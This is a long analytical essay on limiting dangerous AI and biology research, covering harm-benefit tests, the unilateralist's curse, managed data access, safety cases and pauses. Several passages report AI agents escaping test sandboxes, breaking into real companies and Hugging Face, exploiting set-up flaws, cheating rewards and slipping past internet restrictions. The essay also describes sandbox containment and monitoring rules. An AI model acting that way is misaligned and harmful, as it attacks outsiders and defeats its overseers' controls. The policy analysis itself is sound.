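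Reviewers who weigh expected harm against expected benefit start with no presumption for or against restriction. The best argument for this approach is that it counts everybody, including the patients a discovery would help and the victims of its misuse. In practice, harms and benefits are hard to compare. When the US government assessed gain-of-function research, its analysts quantified the risks but described the benefits mainly from interviews with experts. Evans also doubts that saving one person makes up for the killing of another. If a study is expected to save 1,000 people from disease but also to help a murderer kill 1,000, the benefit doesn't obviously offset the harm.

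Evans also finds that reviewers tend to treat benefits as likely and harms as speculative, although both usually depend on many further steps. An attacker has to turn a finding into a weapon, and a scientist's discovery has to become a product that somebody pays to distribute. Evans wants reviewers to be equally sceptical of both. Equal scepticism favours critics of work on altered pandemic viruses, because such a virus can do harm as soon as it escapes, while its benefits need years of further work.

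A precautionary approach requires researchers to justify a study when a mistake could be catastrophic. American policy took this approach in 2017 to research expected to make a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Evans explained in his 2018 article that such a project had to satisfy every principle on a list to go ahead. The reasoning is that a team can still do a study that was wrongly delayed, but nobody can undo a pandemic. In his 2020 chapter, Evans imagines scientists making a strain of measles that kills everyone it infects, and cites a virologist who suggested that making HIV airborne would be an "interesting" study. He argues that no appeal to freedom could justify either study, and that governments should have the power to halt research in acute cases.

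Other people would require anyone imposing a restriction to choose the mildest one that works. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the workshop that a phrase about patients' data, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", could apply to computer-based research. Once a measure has removed most of the danger, a stricter one sacrifices knowledge for little extra safety. This principle can be combined with any of the others, since it limits the restrictions they can justify. But a mild measure sometimes doesn't work. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory pointed out that a biological design tool is hard to release by degrees, because a person either has access to it or doesn't.

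Hagendorff applies much the same principle when he concludes that society should limit how researchers share their findings but leave them free to pursue legitimate questions. Most machine-learning methods have many uses, so a ban on basic research would stop a lot of harmless work. He is inconsistent, though, because he also writes that researchers have a duty to stay out of certain areas altogether when no defence could follow publication. Some such exception is unavoidable, because limits on sharing can't stop an agent from escaping during a test. Hagendorff had less reason to worry about the experiment itself because he wrote in 2019, when his main examples were text generators, fake videos and software that guesses people's private traits.

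How convincing each position is depends on the study. The presumption of free inquiry works badly for airborne HIV and precaution for a multiple-choice exam, so a board needs a way to tell which kind of case it has.

### A test for restriction

A restriction makes sense only if the harm it would prevent is greater than the value of the knowledge and defence that would be lost. Both the harm prevented and the value lost are measured against what would happen without the restriction, so they depend on what everybody else does.

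Researchers often argue that a restriction is pointless because somebody else will do the same work. Hagendorff replies, first, that a team that holds back sets an example others tend to follow and, second, that discoveries aren't inevitable, so researchers can say only that somebody else might make the same one. The second reply is sound. The evidence for the first is weaker than it looks, because several of the studies he cites concern behaviour such as installing solar panels and changing diets. Scientists competing to publish first may react quite differently to a rival's restraint.

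The argument also leaves out who the other people are and what they would do. Suppose publishing a result would enable $10 million of harm and produce useful knowledge and defence worth $6 million (both figures are invented).

| If this team doesn't publish | Harm prevented | Knowledge and defence lost | Net effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else finds the result | $10m | $6m | +$4m |
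| Another team publishes everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Criminals find it, use it just as harmfully and keep it secret | 0 | $6m | −$6m |
| Another team publishes only what defenders need | $10m | 0 | +$10m |

If another team would publish everything, the restriction prevents no harm, but it loses no knowledge either, so the choice hardly matters. The claim that somebody else will do the work counts strongly against a restriction only if the others would use the result and hide it, and it counts in favour if they would be more careful. The same reasoning applies to running a study, since stopping a team with a poor sandbox loses little if a better-equipped team will soon do the work. A board that is unsure which row applies can average across them. If the first and third rows are equally likely, the restriction does on average $1 million more harm than good.

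Shevlane and Dafoe worried that every team could excuse itself by pointing to the others. This is a reason for different institutions to apply the test differently. A university board decides about one team and has to take everyone else's behaviour as given. A large funder or a group of journals can change what the whole field does, so it should ask what would happen if everybody followed its rule.

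An early computational study shows how difficult the test can be to apply. In 2005 two Stanford researchers modelled a terrorist attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin and predicted that it could kill up to 200,000 people, mostly children and the elderly. Critics called the paper a blueprint for terrorists, and the US government asked unsuccessfully for it to be suppressed. The researchers also recommended ways to protect the supply. According to Evans, one of them later claimed that neither the federal nor the state governments had ever acted on the recommendations.

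Whether publication was worth the risk depends partly on whether to count the benefit of a defence that officials could have built but didn't. Evans leaves open whether a benefit should count if people could act on a finding, or only if they probably will. The second standard is better for this test because the estimate of harm also depends on what attackers will probably do. But it could let a government justify suppressing a warning by ignoring it. Officials who ask a team to keep a finding quiet should therefore have to say what they will do about it.

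The harm a restriction does also depends on how long it lasts, and temporary restrictions tend to last longer than planned. In 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in their work on altered H5N1 viruses, which Evans reports lasted nine months. In 2014 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, as *Gain-of-Function Research* describes, and the pause continued until December 2017. A board that restricts a study should set a date for reconsidering the restriction. If it doesn't, it should assume that the knowledge the study would have produced will be unavailable for years.

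Because the test compares totals, it doesn't account for who bears the risk. Evans argues that, other things being equal, it is wrong to expose people to a risk from which they gain nothing, so a study with a large net benefit could still need a restriction to protect them.

### Precaution points both ways

A rule against taking any chance of catastrophe would not remove the need for these estimates. A developer that doesn't test a model also takes a chance, since it may release something dangerous without knowing.

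Suppose a new model has a 10 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe after release. A test would discover the danger in time in half of those cases, but the test itself has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same catastrophe. Testing lowers the total risk to 6 in 10,000 (1 from the test and 5 from release), so it is the cautious choice. If the test would discover the danger only one time in 20, the total would be 10.5 in 10,000, and not testing would be more cautious. The rule can't distinguish these cases, because both options carry some chance of catastrophe in each, so the decision requires an estimate of how well the test works.

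For a developer, the safest course may be neither to test a model nor to release it. A university board rarely has that option, because the models its researchers study are usually on sale already. If the board refuses a study of such a model, any danger the model poses remains, and the researchers lose a chance to find it.

The two risks don't always offset each other. Nobody currently faces airborne HIV, so a team that made it would create nearly all of the danger it hoped to study, and precaution clearly favours stopping. The case for stopping is much less clear when a team tests an ability that a widely used model already has. A cautious reviewer should therefore ask whether the danger would exist without the study, a question that also arose about model organisms.

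### When several teams decide separately

So far the board has judged one study as if nobody else faced the same choice. When several teams could publish the same dangerous result, good judgement by each may not be enough. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with an imaginary group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

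The general problem, called the unilateralist's curse, arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each acts on their own judgement of whether it would do good. The formula for repeated test runs applies here too, with people in place of runs and errors of judgement in place of accidents. If ten teams each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful result to be safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. This can happen even if no team is selfish or reckless and the teams' errors balance out on average, because the most optimistic team's decision determines whether the result is published.

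The reverse problem arises when any one member of a group can stop something. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where a single permanent member can veto a resolution. If ten bodies each have a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly judging harmless work to be dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it.

The table compares several ways of deciding. It assumes that each reviewer has a 10% chance of error in either direction and that the errors are independent.

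| Who decides | Chance of letting a harmful study through | Chance of stopping a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of ten can approve | 65% | Almost zero |
| Any one of ten can veto | Almost zero | 65% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Six of ten must approve | 0.015% | 0.16% |

A majority vote avoids both problems, and even a panel of three does much better than one reviewer. But the improvement depends on the reviewers judging independently. If all ten rely on the same report, they will all be wrong whenever it is, and the vote will be wrong 10% of the time, as a single reviewer would be. To keep their judgments independent, panel members should write down their views before they hear one another's.

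Scientific publishing suffers from both forms of the problem. Imperiale told the workshop that researchers rejected by a strict journal may submit to others until one accepts the paper, which leaves the decision to the most permissive editor. Universities and funders can make the opposite mistake by adding one approval after another. If the university team needed separate permission from its department, its board, its funder and a security office, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, they would block a harmless study 34% of the time.

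This is a problem for what Imperiale called a "Swiss cheese" approach to biosecurity, in which several imperfect layers of control together catch what each would miss. More layers catch more dangerous work, but if every layer has a veto, they also stop more harmless work. One way to avoid this is for reviewers to ask for changes instead of blocking the work. The American Society for Microbiology has a committee that closely reviews potentially dangerous papers, and according to the National Academies' account of the workshop, it had asked for changes but had never rejected a paper on safety or security grounds. A university could similarly let several offices raise concerns and ask for changes, and give a single panel the final vote.

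Teams that don't know about each other can't hold a vote, and they may not be able to discuss a secret without giving it away. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each team ask whether it would still go ahead if it were the only one in favour. A team with a frightening result should wonder why nobody has published it already. Perhaps nobody else has it, or perhaps others do and have decided to keep quiet. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, a person deciding alone should act if they estimate that the net value of acting is above zero. If four people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates. A team has to guess how many others there are, so the model supports caution but can't give the team an exact threshold.

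One objection is that progress often depends on people who defy the majority. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the rebels who were right better than the ones who did damage, and that a wider vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg.

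The model behind the unilateralist's curse assumes that everybody wants the common good and disagrees only because of honest mistakes. Staff who know that their company's agent attacked a stranger have a stake in keeping quiet, so a vote among them would reflect their interests as well as their judgement. The curse is therefore a good reason for a team to consult others before posting a dangerous method, but a poor reason for an employee to stay silent about an accident.

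### Who may decide?

People also disagree about who should vote. Researchers know their own work best. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, said at the workshop that funders can't assess a model's risks as well as its builders can. But Imperiale observed that researchers are optimistic about their work and often don't know what could go wrong. He hadn't heard of the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, until he joined a government advisory board. Hagendorff adds that scientists need publications to advance their careers, which tempts them to play down risks when they assess their own papers.

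Companies know their models well and can change them quickly, but they profit from releasing them. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of taking over decisions about how much risk the public should bear. Their main concern is military AI, but the accusation applies equally to research. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the field of technological risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring a risk, and that society decides whether to accept it.

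Starr also proposed keeping the risk from nuclear power below about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and West contrast limits of this kind with AI frameworks in which companies promise that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or saying how unlikely such an event must be. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a company has kept its promise.

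Companies have good reason to set provisional limits, as their defenders can argue. Khlaaf and West themselves say that governments haven't agreed on acceptable levels of risk, and until they do, a company without its own limits has none. But that doesn't entitle companies to make the final decision. OpenAI defined a Critical hacking ability, tested GPT-6 Astra against that definition and chose the safeguards that followed. It may have done all three well, and its conclusion was inconvenient for the company, but the people whose networks Astra could attack had no say in where the threshold was set.

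Starr's division of labour is also too simple, because measuring a risk involves value judgements, as METR's three scores for one model showed. If anything, this makes Khlaaf and West's complaint more serious, because a company that chooses how to score a test influences the decision before any official sees the result.

Other parts of Khlaaf and West's argument have held up less well. They dismissed much of the testing for dangerous capabilities as speculation about hypothetical scenarios, but agents have since broken into real companies during tests. They also treat AI companies and safety organisations as though both wanted to speed up the adoption of AI, yet METR and Britain's AISI have published findings that developers are unlikely to have welcomed. However, METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff for one of its reports, which is the sort of dependence Khlaaf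 and West have in mind.

The state has a better claim to decide, since voters can remove a government. Hagendorff proposes a national AI agency, similar to the authorities that oversee nuclear energy, which would monitor the technology, keep some findings secret and educate the public about the dangers. He recognises that secrecy can also protect the state itself, for example when an intelligence agency uses dangerous methods that the public doesn't know about, and he thinks democratic oversight may then require openness. But a government's authority stops at its borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies among nations, because if every country makes its own rule, the country most in favour of a project is the most likely to allow it.

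Perhaps the people at risk should decide whether a restriction is justified. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three people who could each take some step. Two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions it would affect are opposed. A vote among the three would wrongly approve it. They also note that such a vote leaves out people who could have gained the ability to act but chose not to because they thought the step was a bad idea. A panel of only scientists who test dangerous capabilities would have the same fault, because colleagues with the strongest doubts may have gone into other work.

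Nobody can ask permission from the owner of a website that an agent might attack by mistake, and a public debate about a secret method would reveal the method. But the public doesn't need to know the details of a study to decide how much risk researchers may impose on outsiders. A legislature or regulator could set that limit in advance, as Starr wanted for nuclear power. Experts could then judge in private whether a given study stays within it.

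No such limit exists for the university team's study, so its board has to choose one without a mandate. It can make the choice more legitimate by including people from outside both the university and the AI industry, and by publishing how much risk it was willing to accept. The team should estimate the danger and explain how it did so, but it shouldn't decide whether strangers ought to accept that danger.

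### Matching obligations to the level of concern

At the National Academies' workshop, Alex John London presented a scale that helps with the earlier question of who has to prove the case. It ranks computer-based biology research by how much concern it raises, and researchers' obligations to manage the risk grow with the concern. Most studies belong near the bottom. London said that all this research might have some potential for misuse, but only a small portion clearly raises the concerns for which governments created special rules. Studies that are worrying but fall outside current definitions lie in between, and their researchers' obligations are the least clear.

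The scale is a drawing without numbers or dividing lines, so a board can't use it to place a study exactly. It is useful because the burden of proof can shift along it, as the obligations do. Near the bottom, the presumption of free inquiry should apply, so a critic should have to show why a study needs any limit. Researchers whose study falls near the top should have to show that it is worth the danger. In between, a board has little choice but to weigh harm against benefit as well as it can.

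Testing a model already on sale with exam questions about published biology is among the least risky of these studies. The test is safe to run, and the answers add little to what the model's users could already obtain. Workshop participants discussed risk assessments even for studies like this. A short assessment does no harm and might reveal that one of the questions describes something hazardous. But the team shouldn't have to wait for a committee, since a delay would lose some knowledge and prevent almost no harm.

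The case for restriction is among the strongest when a team plans to train a genome-design model on viruses that infect people and then release it. The harm could be enormous, and nobody could recall the copies. The team should have to explain what it would learn from this model that it couldn't learn from one trained on harmless viruses. Independent reviewers should examine the plan before training starts, because the model will already exist by the time the team writes a paper. No single team should decide whether to release such a model, because several groups could probably build one, and if each decided alone, the most optimistic group would decide for everyone.

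The work may still be justified in some cases. A developer that has left human viruses out of its training data needs to know how easily somebody could add them back, and an experiment may be the only way to find out. Precaution is therefore some reason to run a tightly controlled version of the study, but hardly any reason to release the model.

A study's place on the scale can also change. Feilim Mac Gabhann of Johns Hopkins University warned the workshop that information harmless today may become dangerous as other tools improve. Nobody can withdraw a published list of designs, so a board should ask how long the list is likely to stay hard to use, and should be more willing to approve the research than the list's publication.

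London designed his scale for biology, but the same reasoning applies to the university team's study, parts of which belong at different points on it. If the mock network is isolated, running the agent is of low concern, and a board member who wants to stop it should have to explain how it could hurt anybody. The prompts are more worrying if they took the team months of skilled work, and in that case the team should have to show why other people need the exact text.

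## Choosing between limits on the work and limits on publication

The university team's study has two dangerous parts, and no single measure deals with both. The agent can attack outsiders only while it is running, and the prompts can help a thief only once he has them. The board can therefore choose limits on the work and on publication separately. For each, it makes sense to start with the lightest measure and go further only if too much danger remains, because heavier measures generally make a study harder to check and repeat, and often give one party more control over what everybody else knows.

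### Saying less about a result

The mildest limit on publication is to report a summary, such as the success rate and a short description of the method, without the logs or the code. This removes most of the data hazard, because an attacker can't do much with a success rate. The summary still conveys the idea, so this limit helps little when the danger is that people will learn an attack is possible at all. A summary also hides mistakes. In the earlier example, a reader with the logs might notice that 20 of the agent's 30 successes depended on an accidental shortcut, which nobody could tell from the 30% success rate alone.

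Redaction removes the sensitive passages and keeps the rest of the account. As the paper on the 40,000 molecules showed, it mainly hinders people who lack the skill to fill in the gaps. It can also protect victims. After its models broke into real companies during tests, Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript and withheld the others for the sake of the organisations affected. It was also discussing a review in which METR would see every transcript and could query the models involved. Combining redaction with outside review is sensible because readers would otherwise have to trust whoever made the cuts.

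### Buying time with a delay

A delay leaves the eventual paper complete, so it costs less in checking than redaction does, but it prevents harm only if somebody uses the time. In the earlier worked example, there are normally 0.10 successful attacks a year, publication raises this to 0.15, and a defence lowers it to 0.05. If the team publishes at once and the defence takes *T* years, the expected number of successes over ten years is

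0.15*T* + 0.05(10 − *T*) = 0.5 + 0.10*T*

Suppose the team instead warns the people who can build the defence, and publishes only when it is ready, after *S* years. The expected number is then

0.10*S* + 0.05(10 − *S*) = 0.5 + 0.05*S*

With these figures, the team should warn the company privately and delay publication unless secrecy would more than double the time the defence takes (*S* > 2*T*). It might, because a company under no public pressure has less reason to hurry. Computer security researchers therefore give the company a deadline, after which they publish whether or not the repair is ready. If no defence can be built, delaying publication only postpones the harm.

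### Releasing in stages

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it wanted to watch for misuse at each size before releasing the next. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), came out in February, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. But two Brown University students published their own version of the largest model in August, more than two months before OpenAI did.

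When OpenAI released the largest model in the last stage, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may mean that the caution was unnecessary, or that few people with bad intentions had yet learned to use the model, and the episode provides no way to tell which. The replication by two students shows more clearly that staged release can withhold a model only until someone else builds it. Until the students did, anyone who wanted to check OpenAI's claims about the largest model needed either the company's permission or the means to rebuild it.

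Staging works better when the developer can go back a step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model built for long tasks that some staff had been allowed to use. The model failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. OpenAI could not have paused access to GPT-2 in this way, because people had already downloaded the weights. A team that releases something in stages should therefore keep it on its own servers while the team is still learning from each stage.

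### Access for approved users

Managed access gives the full material to some people and a summary to everyone else. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., *Science*, 2025) found that software for screening DNA orders could miss harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Before publishing, Wittmann and colleagues worked with the software's makers to improve it, and the updated versions caught more of the redesigned proteins, though not all.

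The article gives the general result, but the team deposited the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation. Applicants must say who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and expert reviewers decide whether to grant access. This arrangement lets specialists check or extend the work, which simply redacting the material would prevent. However, sceptics need an institution's permission before they can look for mistakes in the material.

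Managed access fails if an approved user leaks the material, and the risk grows with the number of users, as it does with the number of test runs. If each user has a 1% chance of leaking it, a leak is about 10% likely with 10 users and 63% likely with 100. Managed access therefore best suits material that few people need.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system of this kind for data that could be used to train an AI model to design dangerous viruses. The system has five Biosecurity Data Levels, and the table gives a simplified description of what belongs in each.

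| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open to everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics among animals | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, inside a secure environment |
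| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users screened beforehand, inside a secure environment |

In the secure environments, researchers would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data, and could take out only results that had passed a check. The operators would also withhold the weights of any model trained on highly hazardous material. Health researchers in England and the United States already work this way with patients' records, though not to train large AI models.

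The proposal assumes that a model learns mainly what its data directly describe. Some evidence supports this, since leaving viruses out of the training data made two biological models worse at tasks involving viruses. But when some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. That supports the idea that the data matter, but also shows how easily someone can add them back. The proposal covers only newly created data, so it can't stop people from using sequences that are already public. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that several models predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If such models keep improving, protecting the rarer laboratory measurements in levels 3 and 4 will achieve less.

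Managed access could considerably burden honest researchers. Committees at the National Institutes of Health, which control access to human genetic data, can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some refusals look arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues want to avoid this with precise rules, guaranteed deadlines, appeals to a neutral body, and public money for the secure environments so that small laboratories can afford them. They would also lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a major outbreak. These protections are as important as the levels themselves, because without them managed access would give whoever runs the committee a veto over research they dislike.

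### Finding the papers that need a limit

A system of levels does little if nobody notices the hazardous papers. Editors and reviewers at *Science* can ask for changes before an article appears, but a preprint goes online before peer review. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find the worrying papers among 52,713 preprints from bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology.

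A program searched the titles and abstracts for words from government lists of dangerous agents and techniques, which left 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. The researchers then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. It scored each paper three times, and the researchers flagged the 232 papers whose average reached 3 on at least one criterion. If the same share held for the other 1,361, the total would be about 550 papers in two years, or 23 a month. A small group of experts could read that many, so the volume would not prevent screening.

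The unreliable scoring is a bigger problem. The researchers measured how well the three rounds of scoring agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, 0.80 is good enough for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. None of the 17 criteria reached 0.80, and eight reached 0.67 (one of them only after rounding). The criterion about routes for making a dangerous agent scored 0.33. GPT-4.1 gave the screened papers an average score of 1.16, whereas a second language model gave them 0.19, so the number of flags may depend mostly on which model reads the papers. The paper also labels several criteria inconsistently, which makes it hard to say what a flag means.

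Experts also did not check the flags on any large scale, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't measure whether anyone could do harm with a paper. Both models gave papers from outside biology scores near zero, so the method can at least tell virology from computer science, but that is weak support for using it to restrict anything. Reviewers might reasonably use it to choose which papers to read first. However, it would miss much of the hazard in computational studies, which usually lies in the code, the weights or a file of sequences rather than in the abstract.

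### Withholding everything

Complete secrecy keeps both the idea and the details from spreading, at least until someone else has the same idea. It is also the easiest measure to abuse, because outsiders cannot tell whether the withheld work is dangerous or just embarrassing.

For example, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that American officials finalised a voluntary framework for testing leading models by the start of August 2026 but were still keeping it confidential in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say who took part. Hiding the exact test questions makes sense, because developers could train their models on them, but it is harder to see why the public shouldn't know what counts as a pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, asked the White House to publish the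 framework on roughly these grounds.

Complete secrecy would be excessive for the university team. It would keep small companies from hearing and acting on the team's advice, and AISI has already published stronger results of the same kind. If the prompts are the only sensitive part, the team can describe them in general terms and give the exact text to other researchers who want to repeat the test.

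### Asking an outsider to review the plan

The lightest limit on the work itself is to have somebody outside the team read the plan before the first run. An outsider is more likely to ask obvious questions, such as whether anybody has checked that the machines are offline. Review takes some time and requires the team to share confidential plans, but it needn't change the experiment.

Review fails when the reviewer has no power or no independence. Hatheway (2026) made both complaints about an early version of the government's scheme in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Officials and industry executives would have designed the review together, and a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a release. Her point about power is a little too strong, since a review with no formal consequences can still embarrass a company into changing its plans. But that works only if the result becomes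 public, and under this scheme nobody has to publish it. A university board is in a better position if it has someone who understands sandboxes, because it can refuse a study.

### Conditions for containing an agent

Review can lead to specific conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets some of the most detailed, which apply to every outside organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and connects only to the model. Testers must verify this before every evaluation and should also confirm that each task has a solution.

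Before the real test, the testers ask the model to break out of the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Running a dangerous-capability evaluation therefore requires running a smaller one first. During the test, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model leaves its permitted scope. The prompt has to state the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the connection turns out to be live. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and may convince the model that real companies are imaginary.

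Anthropic's review of its recent internal evaluations suggests that such layers are needed. The company found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tools to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several set-up mistakes that models had exploited, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. These findings are self-reported, but Anthropic would probably have left out the mistakes if it were trying to look good.

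OpenAI has gone further in one respect. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company now trains its leading models with no live internet access and keeps having its strongest models attack the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, and the tighter security caused significant costs and delays to research. If an alert suggests that a model has broken a critical boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

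A university with one isolated computer can meet most of these conditions cheaply, but they are harder on small organisations that test commercial models. The companies whose models are being tested set the conditions, so a developer could drive away an unwelcome evaluator by making them too expensive to meet. There is no sign that Anthropic has done so, but it would be better for a neutral body to write such rules. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Its neutrality will depend on who else gets a vote.

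### A written argument that the study is safe

A team can do everything its conditions require and still have an unsafe study. A heavier requirement is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of leading AI models also use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

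The university team's safety case could be two pages long. Its main claim would be that the agent can't harm anybody outside the laboratory. One supporting claim might be that the machine isn't connected to any other network, and the evidence would be a signed record of someone checking this. Another might be that somebody would stop a bad run in time, and the evidence would be a drill in which a colleague triggers an alarm and measures how long the team takes to respond. If the team is using a commercial model over the internet, the first supporting claim is false, and the team would have to notice this when writing it down. They would then have to argue that the connection leads only to the provider.

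On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed something similar for its own most advanced work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because it is harder to argue rigorously about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants.

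A Chinese-language account, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. A run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Such a rule might have prevented the delay in the 2026 incident, in which a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes but the run continued for hours.

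Giving every reviewer a veto makes mistaken refusals more likely. If three reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a harmless run, at least one will block it 27% of the time. If each also has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run, all three will approve it only 0.1% of the time. Both figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, which colleagues who read the same document and depend on the same product won't do. The dissenting report offers some protection against this, although its author also works for the company.

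thezvi, a frequent commentator on AI, doubts that the proposal is sufficient but thinks it would be a great improvement if OpenAI really carried it out. By November, OpenAI was saying that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing down releases. A slower release is a real cost, so the requirements are probably more than paperwork. Outsiders would need to see at least one of the documents to know whether the arguments are any good.

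### Pausing the work

A pause removes all the danger of running a study for as long as it lasts. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July 2026, the day it began searching its records and found signs that models had reached the internet. The internal tests resumed soon afterward. The external tests were running again under the new conditions by 31 August, after a halt of at most 39 days. Anthropic also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and part of it was still waiting for review at the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported the same pauses but relied on the company's own post, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

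This compares well with the pauses in influenza research, one of which ran for many months beyond its planned 60 days. One likely reason is that Anthropic knew what it had to repair, whereas a government that stops a whole field has to agree on new rules before work can resume. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to finish quickly, which is helpful if the repairs are good but worrying if they aren't.

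How useful a pause is depends on the work done during it. In April, before any of the July disclosures, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only after repairs. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It paused some training for two weeks in August and tightened its security, but in September an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and the company paused again.

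Pauses also stop useful work. The evaluations that Anthropic suspended let outsiders learn what its unreleased models could do. If a company suspends the tests of a model but releases it on schedule, the public faces the same danger with less information about it. Anyone who pauses an evaluation should therefore ask whether the decision that depends on it can also wait. OpenAI still had a significant number of jobs on hold in mid-August, and it moved safety and alignment research to the secure systems first. That order is sensible because this research is the most likely to make such pauses unnecessary.

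### Banning it

A ban makes sense only when no condition would make a study acceptable, as with a plan to build and release a powerful tool for designing viruses that infect humans. A ban is hard to enforce because a forbidden experiment on a private computer looks much like any other program. It also stops other researchers from checking the finding that led to the ban.

Broad restrictions can discourage work that nobody meant to stop. In June 2026 the Trump administration cracked down on Anthropic to avert what it feared would be a hacking crisis. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that dozens of prominent security leaders warned this could weaken American defences. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". These were predictions by people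 whose work depends on such models, not measurements of lost research. Their concern is plausible, though, because finding a weakness to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. A ban on a specific act, such as running an attack agent on the open internet without monitoring, would do less damage than a ban on a whole subject.

### When a company edits its investigators

Several of these measures rely on an outsider who sees what the public can't. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate how its agents had behaved. According to their report, which METR and Redwood published in August 2026, OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. The report begins with a statement on whether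 OpenAI had removed anything else important to their conclusions.

The statement says OpenAI removed nothing of that kind except where the report marks a cut. One marked cut concerns how the company had trained and used the research model behind about 95% of the agents. The stated reason was to protect intellectual property. The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions, none of them about how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators could not query the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The agreed scope and the cut therefore both kept outsiders from examining the model's training, the most important subject for anyone who wants to know whether the behaviour could happen again. In its own published explanation, OpenAI blames a training run that accidentally rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, but the investigators were not asked to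 confirm this.

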